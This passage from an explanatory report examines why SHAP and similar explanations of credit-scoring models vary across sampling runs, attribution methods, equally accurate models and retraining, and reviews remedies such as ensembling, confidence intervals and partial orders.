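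In the scorecard, sampling groups of features causes no error, since a feature adds the same number of points to every group, but sampling the reference group can change how the features rank. The applicant scored below the average for all applicants by 30 points on payment history, 20 on utilisation and 15 on length of history. If points on each feature have a standard deviation of 25 and the software uses 100 random applicants as the reference, the reference average for each feature has a standard error of 25/√100 = 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, payment history drops below utilisation in about 0.2 percent of runs, and utilisation drops below length of history in about 8 percent.

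### The standard error of a sampled Shapley value

The simplest estimator draws n groups of features, with the probabilities in Shapley's formula, and averages the change in output when feature j joins each one:

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = v(S_i \cup \{j\}) - v(S_i)$$

Its standard error comes from the spread of those changes:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_j) = \frac{s_j}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s_j^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\delta_i - \hat\phi_j)^2$$

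*SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

Suppose two inputs have true contributions of 0.10 and 0.08, a single draw has a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 for each, and the errors are independent. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of σ√(2/n), so the chance that they come out in the wrong order is

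$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.10-0.08}{0.2\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Draws per input | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.028 | 24% |
| 500 | 0.013 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.1% |

With 100 draws, each estimate is typically off by about 0.02, which is as large as the gap between the two inputs, so their order is unreliable. If the gap were half as wide, the lender would need four times as many draws for the same reliability.

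KernelSHAP estimates all the contributions together in one regression, and its errors are harder to analyse. Covert and Lee (*Improving KernelSHAP*, 2020) compared it with a version they had proved unbiased. Across 250 runs on one prediction from census data, almost all of KernelSHAP's error was random variation rather than bias, and its estimates varied less than those of the unbiased version. Covert and Lee also found that the estimates settle faster if the software pairs each sampled group of features with the group of all the others.

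The confidence interval is based on the central limit theorem, which describes what happens as the number of draws grows without limit. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) argues that nobody knows how far off the interval is after a finite number of draws. In the example that *Shapley Values* (2025) tested, the theory already predicted KernelSHAP's error accurately with 256 sampled groups. The objection is stronger for a feature that matters only in rare combinations. If the feature changes the output in one group out of 1,000, 100 draws will miss the effect about nine times in ten, and in those cases the software will report a contribution of zero with a standard error of zero.

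### Measuring agreement

Researchers use several measures to compare two explanations of the same case, whether they come from two runs or from two methods. They normally rank the d features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. Besides top-k agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, three measures are widely used:

- **Sign agreement** is stricter than top-k agreement, and counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations.
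- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's) compares the whole order. If a feature has rank rᵢ in one explanation and rᵢ′ in the other, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r_i')^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

- **Rank-biased overlap** (RBO) combines the top-1 agreement, the top-2 agreement and so on, with most weight on the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d$$

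Here A_ℓ is the top-ℓ agreement, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights shrink.

Suppose three programs explain one refusal by a model with six inputs. Each entry gives the input's rank and whether it counted for or against the applicant:

| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilisation | 1, against | 3, for | 1, against |
| Payment history | 2, against | 2, for | 4, against |
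| Length of history | 3, against | 1, against | 5, against |
| Recent inquiries | 4, against | 4, against | 2, against |
| Types of credit | 5, against | 5, against | 3, against |
| New accounts | 6, against | 6, against | 6, against |

With k = 3 and p = 5/6, the measures are:

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-3 agreement | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.77 | 0.54 |
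| Rank-biased overlap | 0.76 | 0.83 |

A and B have perfect top-3 agreement, although they name different top reasons and B counts two of A's three reasons in the applicant's favour. By rank-biased overlap, C is closer to A than B is, because A and C agree on the top reason.

Agreement can also be high by chance. Two random rankings of d features have an average top-k agreement of k/d, so a score of 0.7 is far above chance for the top 5 of 100 features but no better than chance for the top 5 of 7.

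### Different reasons from the same program

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations change when someone runs the software again. They use "explanation multiplicity" to mean that one case has several substantially different explanations, each valid by the method's own rules. Their four main data sets were German Credit (988 loan applicants), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers), a census income set (45,960 people) and a diabetes set (392 patients). On each one they trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They kept the trained model fixed and explained each test case five times, each time with a new sample of 100 people as the reference, then compared all ten pairs of runs.

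To judge whether a difference was large, the researchers simulated random explanations. For the sizes of the attributions, the simulation spread a fixed total of 0.4 randomly over the features. For the rankings, it made two slightly shuffled copies of one order, and a copy was less likely the more pairs of features it reversed. They then counted the pairs of real runs that differed by more than a threshold taken from the simulations.

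The explanations looked stable when compared by the sizes of their attributions, with about 0 percent of pairs above the threshold, but not when compared by their top-3 lists. For the FT-Transformer with randomly chosen reference people, the share of top-3 pairs above the threshold was 24 percent on the income data, 28 percent on German Credit, 30 percent on the diabetes data and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit. Replacing even one feature was enough to exceed the threshold, so the four figures are the share of pairs in which two runs named different sets of three features, and the simulation matters little for them.

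A swap between the third and fourth features would be a minor problem, and the top feature usually stayed the same on the smaller data sets. It differed in 4 percent of pairs on German Credit and 6 percent on the diabetes data, but in 43 percent on Give Me Some Credit. The Give Me Some Credit model had ten inputs, so the software could evaluate all 1,024 groups of them, and the noise almost certainly came from the reference sample. Increasing that sample from 100 to 1,600 people reduced the share of pairs with different top-3 lists from 49 to 19 percent. German Credit has 16 inputs and therefore 65,536 groups, of which the software evaluated at most 1,024. With the whole training set as the reference, 9 to 13 percent of pairs from the neural networks on German Credit still differed.

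Explanations may be less consistent for models with hundreds of inputs. On a heart-rhythm data set with 278 features, the top-3 lists differed in 78 to 84 percent of pairs, and the top feature differed in 34 to 38 percent.

A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation either. The FT-Transformer gave one German applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad credit risk. One run attributed the refusal to the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan, while another attributed it to savings, the checking account and credit history. Over five runs, the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and no feature was in the top three more than three times.

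This applicant is an extreme case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Explanations generally varied less for confident predictions than for borderline ones, although for several models on Give Me Some Credit they varied more. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when all the contributions to a prediction are small, they are also close together, so a little noise can reorder them.

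### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave the conflict between methods its name. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the result. All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable across methods, since LIME's are regression coefficients and SHAP's are shares of a prediction.

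The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP. The others were integrated gradients and three more methods that use the slope of the model's output:

- The plain gradient is the slope at the case itself.
- SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the case.
- Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value.

They either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used well over the recommended number, so sampling noise should explain little of what they found.

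One of the models was a neural network that imitated COMPAS risk scores from seven features. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Top-5 agreement was somewhat better, but chance alone would give 0.71 with seven features, and the study's threshold for non-trivial disagreement was 0.75. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, which has more features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

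The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on images. When the features were patches of an image, LIME and KernelSHAP had a top-k agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to a second group of 25 people, about half of whom had also been interviewees, and asked which one they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults in a model, because an explanation that reveals a fault is likely to look wrong. Of the 14 people who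 had seen such conflicts at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear way to decide.

Only two of the 14 suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that faithfulness measures can also conflict with each other on tabular data.

A more recent credit study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), shows how much the choice of agreement measure still matters. It explained a combination of several models with SHAP and LIME, and averaged each method's explanations over test cases. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.43. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

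### Error, or answers to different questions

Two exact methods can disagree even when the model is a simple formula. In the invented credit score from the previous section, each recent inquiry lowered the score by 15 points, and moving from 0 to 100 percent utilisation lowered it by 100. Take an applicant with 6 inquiries and 85 percent utilisation, and a reference person with 1 inquiry and 30 percent. The Shapley values are −75 for inquiries and −55 for utilisation, so inquiries rank first. The plain gradient is −15 for inquiries and −100 for utilisation, so utilisation ranks first. (If the lender recorded utilisation in percentage points, its gradient would be −1 and it would rank second.) Both methods are correct, but Shapley values divide the score difference between the two people among the inputs, while the gradient measures how the score responds to one more unit of each input.

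Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures slopes, while the second also uses the feature's value.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and set of perturbations. They recommend checking first whether both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then whether their value functions and references match, and then how large each method's approximation error is. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after all these checks. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) offers a practical test for the last check. It reruns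 the unchanged set-up with different seeds and treats a change as large only if it exceeds 95 percent of the differences that repetition alone produces.

*XALIGN* (2026) draws a more practical lesson from case studies on German Credit and weather data. It treats agreement among KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses the structure of decision trees) as a sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason for an analyst to look more closely. The advice about disagreement is sensible, since LIME and SHAP can diverge where features interact or where the model has little data. Agreement is weaker evidence, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP estimate the same values when their settings match. Their agreement is then mainly a check on the arithmetic, and it won't reveal that both used an unsuitable reference.

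Some disagreement is plainly error. In Blattner and colleagues' tests of commercial tools, LIME's reasons for refusals by complex credit models were barely better than random features, and it is hard to think of a question that such reasons answer well. But much of the published disagreement, especially among gradient methods, seems to arise because the methods answer different questions. Even so, a loan refusal notice has to explain why the lender turned this person down, so a correct answer to another question should not be used in it.

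### What seeds, averages and intervals repair

Explanations can be repeatable without being accurate, as they would be from software that cited card utilisation for every applicant. Some SHAP users replace the reference group with a few typical profiles constructed by a clustering method called k-means, which makes repeated runs almost identical. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared the resulting top-3 lists with those from the full reference group. The lists differed in 89 percent of comparisons with k-means, against 6 percent with randomly chosen people. The researchers point out that the typical profiles define a different reference, so the k-means lists may be stable but answer a different question from the one users meant to ask.

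Fixing the random seed lets an auditor reproduce a letter exactly, but does not make the letter more accurate. In the example with 100 draws, the lender has a 24 percent chance of getting the two inputs in the wrong order, and with a fixed seed every later run would repeat the mistake. If all the letters share a reference sample whose members average 5 points too many on utilisation, every applicant's shortfall on it will be 5 points too large. Hwang and colleagues also report that KernelSHAP's seed setting does not control all of the software's sampling of groups, so using it may not make a letter reproducible.

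Averaging repeated runs reduces noise. Averaging five runs of 100 draws is as good as one run of 500, and cuts the chance of the wrong order from 24 to 6 percent. Repeated runs can take a long time, since a single run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Like a larger sample, averaging cannot correct an unsuitable reference or a poor surrogate. If two methods address different questions, the average of their results would not be a valid answer to either question.

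A confidence interval shows how large the noise is but doesn't reduce it. With 100 draws, the intervals in the example are about 0.10 ± 0.04 and 0.08 ± 0.04, so the order is uncertain. With 2,000 draws, they shrink to ± 0.009 and no longer overlap. These intervals cover only the sampling error around the quantity the software estimates. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) computes another kind of interval, the range of values a SHAP score could take under every plausible distribution of the data. For one case in a housing data set, income and closeness to the ocean were the top two features under all of these distributions, but with a small sample their order could depend on which distribution was true.

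Software can also stop sampling automatically. The package described in *shapr* (2025) keeps evaluating more groups of features until the estimated variances are small enough. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) argues that it is a mistake to stop as soon as the ranking looks statistically significant, because every extra check is another chance to be misled by noise. Goldwasser and Hooker adapt a test that allows for repeated checking and use it to keep sampling until the top features are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

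The method can verify either the order of the top features or only which features belong in the top group. Group membership matters more for a credit notice with room for four reasons, so the lender has to establish that the fourth reason outranks the fifth. If thousands of draws cannot show which of the two ranks higher, both contributed almost equally to the refusal, and the applicant has about as much reason to be told one as the other.

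## Equally accurate models with different explanations

More draws can make the explanation of one model more precise, but the lender could usually have deployed another model that predicts default about as well. Two teams with the same loan records may choose different model types, settings or just random seeds, and end up with similar accuracy but different reasons for the same refusal. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

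The Rashomon set is the set of models for one task whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it as

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here 𝓕 is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on cases outside its training data, L* is the lowest error in the collection, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model gets 15 percent of cases wrong and ε is 0.01, every model that gets at most 16 percent wrong belongs to the set.

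Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that researchers can compute the complete set of about equally accurate models for small decision trees and for linear models. For neural networks, they have to train a limited number and keep the accurate ones, so they see only part of the set.

### Two correlated inputs

Let x₁ be an applicant's card utilisation and x₂ their total card balance, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of ρ. Suppose that the outcome depends equally on both, y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + noise, where the noise is independent of the inputs and has a variance of 1. Now consider all the models that give a share t of the weight to the balance:

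$$f_t(x) = (1-t)\,x_1 + t\,x_2$$

The noise adds 1 to every model's expected squared error, and a wrong split adds the rest:

$$E\bigl[(y-f_t)^2\bigr] = 1 + \left(t-\tfrac12\right)^2 E\bigl[(x_1-x_2)^2\bigr] = 1 + 2(1-\rho)\left(t-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The best model has t = ½ and an error of 1. A model is in the Rashomon set if |t − ½| is at most √(ε / 2(1 − ρ)). With ε = 0.01, the range is:

| Correlation ρ | Share of the weight that the balance can have |
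| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 0 to 1 |

At a correlation of 0.98, a model that uses only utilisation and a model that uses only the balance both have an error of 1.01. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both inputs gets a score of 1 from every model in the set. The interventional Shapley values describe each model exactly. They are 1 − t for utilisation and t for the balance, so utilisation gets all the credit in the model that uses only utilisation and none in the model that uses only the balance.

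Conditional Shapley values would hide most of this conflict, because they give almost equal credit to inputs this closely correlated, even if the model ignores one of them.

### Disagreement in predictions and in explanations

Two models can also make different predictions but give the same explanation. For example, two lenders might use scorecards with a pass mark of 150 that are identical except that one gives every applicant 3 points fewer. An applicant who scores 151 on one scores 148 on the other, so one lender approves the application and the other refuses it. The average score for all applicants is also 3 points lower on the second scorecard, so an explanation based on the applicant's shortfalls from the average is the same for both.

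Researchers call these two kinds of disagreement predictive multiplicity and explanatory multiplicity. In *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025) treat both as forms of the arbitrariness in choosing one model from a set of good ones. They distinguish this arbitrariness from ordinary uncertainty and variance.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) gave an early direct statement of the problem for automated decisions in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*. They concluded that several models of nearly equal accuracy can lead to "inconsistent and even contradicting explanations". According to *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023), Brunet and colleagues also found that disagreement among predictions doesn't reliably indicate disagreement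 among explanations. A lender therefore can't find the unstable explanations just by looking for applicants on whom its candidate models disagree.

Apicella and colleagues tested how these things relate in neural networks. They used three data sets of numerical measurements (of spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two collections of images. For each, they trained one pool of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, one that differed only in the order of the training data, and one that differed only in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A fourth pool varied all three. They counted the models within the tolerance, measured the share of cases on which at least two of those models disagreed, and compared the top features of models that predicted the same class.

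On the numerical data, varying the starting weights generally produced the smallest Rashomon sets, because the accuracy of those networks varied most. The networks in these small sets also disagreed most about predictions and usually had the least overlap in their top features. Changing the data order or the dropout gave larger sets whose networks were more alike. On the images, the three sources of randomness differed much less in their effects. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how much its explanations vary, though the sizes of these differences may not carry over to credit, because none of the tasks is a decision about a person.

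### Trees against linear models

The type of model may affect explanations more than the seed does. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained a logistic regression and four models built from decision trees, including XGBoost, on each of 24 public data sets. The study kept the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68 percent of the total, and used SHAP to rank the features of each case. Comparing the rankings for every pair of models on each of these cases gave 93,510 comparisons.

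| Pair | Comparisons | Mean rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tree models | 56,106 | 0.68 |
| A tree model and the logistic regression | 37,404 | 0.42 |

At least one of the top three features differed in 77 percent of comparisons. In census data, XGBoost and the logistic regression predicted the same income class for 200 people, but their top three features differed for 199 of them. XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination would therefore have found a reason to investigate further in the logistic regression's explanations but not in XGBoost's.

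Some of this gap may not come from the type of model. The study matched models on the predicted class and not on the score, so one model's risk estimate could be 51 percent and another's 95 percent. It also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and if their value functions or outputs differed, the two programs were measuring partly different things. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models, the gap was 0.08 instead of 0.26. That test covered five data sets. Thackshanaramana explains the smaller gap by saying that LIME's straight-line fits make different models look alike.

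Neural networks fit the account poorly. In a separate comparison, two networks had a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with each other, only slightly higher than their 0.51 with trees or linear models. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this as a limitation.

To rule out randomness, the study also compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds. Their explanations had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and the logistic regression. But Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, points out that boosted trees are deterministic unless the software samples rows or columns of the data. Thackshanaramana's main experiment used default settings. If this one did too, it may have compared identical models, and the perfect correlation would not be evidence that explanations are unaffected by the seed.

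### Whether more data would close the gap

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem according to which the gap between tree and linear explanations never vanishes, however much data there is. The argument runs as follows:

1. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value depends on that feature alone, so it cannot reflect an interaction.
2. If the true relationship contains an interaction, a tree model learns it, and its Shapley values for the two features involved depend on both.
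3. As the data grow, two tree models approach the same function and their explanations converge, while the linear model's explanation stays different.

The theorem assumes that the true relationship contains at least one interaction, that the tree models reach the best possible function, that the interacting features are not perfectly correlated, and that the two models predict the same class for every case in the data.

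That last condition is hard to meet along with the others. In the proof's example, the outcome is 1 when the product of two inputs exceeds a threshold. No linear model can represent this, so with enough data the tree and the linear model will predict different classes for some cases. The theorem can therefore apply only to interactions that change scores without moving anyone across the cut-off.

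The proof also relies on cases in which the interaction reverses the sign of a feature's contribution, and a weak interaction may not reverse any signs. For example, multiplying a contribution by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 never changes its sign. The ranking could still change for applicants whose contributions are close together, but the proof does not establish how often this happens.

Interactions are also not necessary for a lasting gap, contrary to the theorem. If very short and very long loans are both risky, a tree can capture that curved relationship, which a linear model would miss, even when no features interact.

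More data will not help a linear model learn a relationship that it cannot represent, but it would make the model's weaker predictions easier to detect. The logistic regression averaged 79.2 percent accuracy in the study, against 81.8 to 82.7 percent for the tree models. With the tolerance of one percentage point that Bensmail uses, the average logistic regression would fall outside the Rashomon set. Some of the reported disagreement is therefore between more and less accurate models, and a lender could resolve it by choosing the more accurate one.

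### A setting that selects the reported genes

Bensmail's experiment shows that explanations can differ a good deal even within one simple type of model and without random seeds. It used logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Such models usually include a penalty on large weights, and the user must set its strength. In the two-input example, a penalty on the squared weights would favour t = ½, which minimises (1 − t)² + t².

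Bensmail divided the patients into training and test groups in 100 different ways and fitted models with 100 penalty strengths to each division, making 10,000 models in total. The strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points on average, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions when the penalty was strong, and in none when it was weak. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions when the penalty was strong, and in 87 when it was weak.

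Researchers often try a grid of penalty strengths, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this twice, once with a grid centred on a strong penalty and once with a grid centred on a weak one. After removing 25 genes that both kinds of model shared, each researcher picked ten candidates from each grid for further study. The two lists had 2.4 genes in common on average, although the accuracy of the models differed by only 0.06 percentage points. A routine technical choice can therefore determine most of the genes a laboratory goes on to test. Because these explanations average over many patients, they do not show how much one patient's explanation would change.

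### Averaging the models

One response is ensembling, which means training several models and using their average prediction. Shapley values for a fixed reference are linear in the model, so the explanation of an average of n models is the average of their explanations:

$$\phi_i\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n} f_m\right) = \frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\phi_i(f_m)$$

If the contribution of utilisation has a standard deviation of s across independently trained models, it has a standard deviation of s/√n across ensembles that each average n such models. Averaging 25 models instead of using one reduces the standard deviation to a fifth.

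Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They then estimated the chance that two networks, or two ensembles, would name the same top five features with the same signs. These are their results for a version of SHAP designed for neural networks:

| Data set | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Ensembles of four, with shortcuts |
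| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home equity loans | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Default Credit | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |
| Census income | 63% | 75% | 81% |

The shortcuts create extra models without training each one from scratch. One adds a little random noise to the weights of a trained network. The other finds a path between two networks along which the error stays almost constant, and takes models from that path. Larger ensembles helped more, without reducing accuracy. When Ley and colleagues explained the Give Me Some Credit models by their gradients, the median chance of an exact match rose from 50 percent for single networks to 95 percent for ensembles of 20.

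The main drawback is the extra computation, since the lender has to train several networks and run all of them for every applicant, including any extra ones from the shortcuts. The explanations also converge only on the average for one set of training choices. Ley and colleagues used one group of settings for each data set, and a lender with different settings could converge on different reasons, as Bensmail's simulated researchers did.

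A lender might average the explanations from 20 networks without deploying the ensemble. If one network makes the decision and the letter reports the average, the letter may not describe any model the lender used. Bensmail found that, for 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the reported gene list combined the two kinds of genes more fully than any single model behind it.

Haghighat and colleagues instead edit the models' predictions until they agree. Their main method finds the two models that disagree most and the cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It checks the recorded outcomes for those cases, corrects whichever model did worse, and keeps the correction only if the error falls. Across 25 good models of census income, this cut the disagreement rate by more than 99 percent and slightly raised accuracy. On COMPAS, it cut disagreement by a similar amount, but accuracy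 fell by 0.7 percent. Haghighat and colleagues did not measure explanations, and models that agree on every prediction can still have different ones. They suggest training one interpretable model on the reconciled predictions, which would at least leave a single model to explain.

### Ranges and partial orders

A lender can also keep the disagreement visible. Suppose it has three equally accurate scorecards, each of which gives the applicant 110 points and the reference 152:

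| Scorecard | Payment history | Utilisation | Length of history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 35 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| C | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Range | 5 to 16 | 14 to 35 | 2 to 12 |

A partial order keeps only the comparisons on which all the models agree. Bensmail describes earlier work by Laberge and others that applies this idea to the Rashomon set. Here payment history and utilisation both outrank length of history on every scorecard, but neither outranks the other on all three. The ranges for payment history and length of history overlap, so the ranges alone would not show that payment history ranks higher on every scorecard.

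Ranges and partial orders are less informative than a single model's explanation. In the two-input example with a correlation of 0.98, the range for each input is 0 to 1 and the partial order is empty. Both also depend on the tolerance ε, because a larger ε admits more models, and each added model can widen a range or remove an ordering that the others shared. For neural networks, a sample of models will usually miss the extremes, so the estimated ranges will be too narrow.

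Thackshanaramana proposes calculating, for each case, the average rank correlation between the explanations from all pairs of models that agree on the prediction. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same data sets as this check, so they may work less well on other data.

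### Simpler models

Simpler types of model tend to agree more among themselves. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, the rank correlation was below 0.5 for 7 percent of pairs of linear models, 10 percent of pairs of tree models and 34 percent of pairs of neural networks.

On those data sets, choosing the logistic regression would have lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on average. The loss may be smaller where it matters most, on tasks with many nearly optimal models, because some of those models are likely to be simple, according to work cited by Apicella and colleagues. But there can still be several simple models to choose from. Bensmail's models were all logistic regressions, and the lender with scorecards A, B and C would still have to pick one.

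### Picking the model for its explanation

Someone who wants a particular explanation can search the Rashomon set for a model that supplies it. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the one with a statistically significant result. A lender might look for a model in which a protected characteristic seems not to matter. Faithfulness tests would not expose the search, because the explanation can be correct for the chosen model.

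Sharma and colleagues trained random forests with default settings on 23 public data sets, noted the most important feature in each, and let automated software search for other models for an hour. They then looked for more accurate models in which that feature was outside the top three. They found none for about a third of the data sets. For a similar share, the feature was outside the top three in almost every more accurate model, so the random forest's explanation was the unusual one.

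Searching for accuracy and the desired explanation together was quicker. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 data sets. Fourteen of those took under six minutes each, and the other, German Credit, took 55 minutes. A random forest with default settings is a fairly low standard for accuracy, so some of these models may have been much less accurate than the best available.

Redundant features make the manipulation easier. In simulations, the researchers could move credit between two inputs that carried much the same information, but not when an input carried information of its own. In the table for the two-input example, the balance's share can likewise move only between 0.43 and 0.57 when the inputs are uncorrelated. Across the data sets, every attempt at manipulation failed for 20 of the 92 features that the researchers targeted.

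They present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. An auditor with access to the data could run a similar search, plot how the feature's importance varies across good models, and see where the lender's figure falls. An extreme value would justify questions but wouldn't prove dishonesty, since an honest developer can also end up with an unusual model. Registering the planned analysis in advance would help more, if the plan covers the model types and their settings.

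The same freedom can benefit applicants. Haghighat and colleagues note that a developer can use it to choose a fairer or more interpretable model without losing accuracy. The search is much the same in both cases, so an auditor would need to know what the developer was looking for and whether they disclosed it.

### Which explanation a person is owed

A refused applicant who wants to check the lender's facts needs an explanation of the deployed model. If that model uses only utilisation, but the letter cites the card balance because most equally accurate models use it, correcting an error in the balance would not change the decision. The rule that reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored also supports explaining the deployed model.

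The lender's choice of model may be part of why it refused the application. If 40 of 100 equally accurate models would have approved it, the explanation "your utilisation was too high" leaves out something important. Haghighat and colleagues call this a "crisis of justifiability", in which a refused person may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) adds that research has concentrated on predictions and neglected the many other ways in which the final choice of model affects a person.

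The argument is weaker when all the equally accurate models lead to a refusal and differ only in their explanations. The lender would then have refused the applicant whichever model it used, and the other models' explanations would not help the applicant correct a file that only the deployed model will score. But knowing that these explanations differ would give the applicant less reason to treat the stated reason as a fact about how similar borrowers behave. The whole set of models is a better guide to that behavior than one model. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx and colleagues, 2022) goes further and constructs a set of explanations that, with high probability, includes the one for the unknown process that generated the data.

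Thackshanaramana would send cases with low agreement to a human reviewer instead of giving the person any model's explanation. This seems wrong once the lender has refused a loan, because disagreement among other models does not make the deployed model's explanation wrong. It would be more reasonable to give the applicant the deployed model's reasons, tell them if equally accurate models would have approved the loan, and leave the wider comparison of reasons to auditors. Lenders would have to keep the models they rejected, and someone would have to decide which of them to include in the comparison. A lender allowed to set the tolerance and choose the candidate models could train 100 nearly identical ones and report that they all agreed.

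## What retraining and updates do to explanations

Even a lender that has settled on one of many equally accurate models will eventually replace it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives examples from hospitals of why models go out of date: new record-keeping software stores the same facts in another format, wealthier patients move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis sends many more people to the doctor. Some developers update a model only when someone notices a problem, while others feed new data into it continuously. After an update, the lender's software may give different reasons for the same file. This is explanation drift, which differs from the case where the applicants change but the model stays fixed.

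### Finding out what changed

At least seven things could be responsible when the reasons for an unchanged file are different. A lender can test each of them by changing it alone:

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
| --- | --- |
| New data | Retrain the same type of model on the larger data set, with the same features and settings |
| New labels | Retrain on the same cases with the revised outcomes |
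| Training randomness | Retrain on the old data with other random seeds |
| New model class | Fit the new type of model to the old data |
| Changed features | Refit the old type of model with the new list of features |
| Refreshed background data | Keep the model, and explain it against the old and the new reference group |
| New version of the explanation software | Keep the model and the reference, and run both versions with the same seed |

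The effects of new data and randomness are hard to separate. Fixing the seed doesn't help much, because software that shuffles a longer list of cases will put them in a different order anyway. It makes sense to start with the randomness test, because the new data matter only if they change the explanations more than a change of seed does. All seven tests require the lender to have kept the old data, code, reference group and software, which it may not have done.

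*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) discusses chains of models, such as a bank's model that uses a credit score from another company's model. If that company updates its model, the reasons for the bank's refusals may change even if the bank changes nothing.

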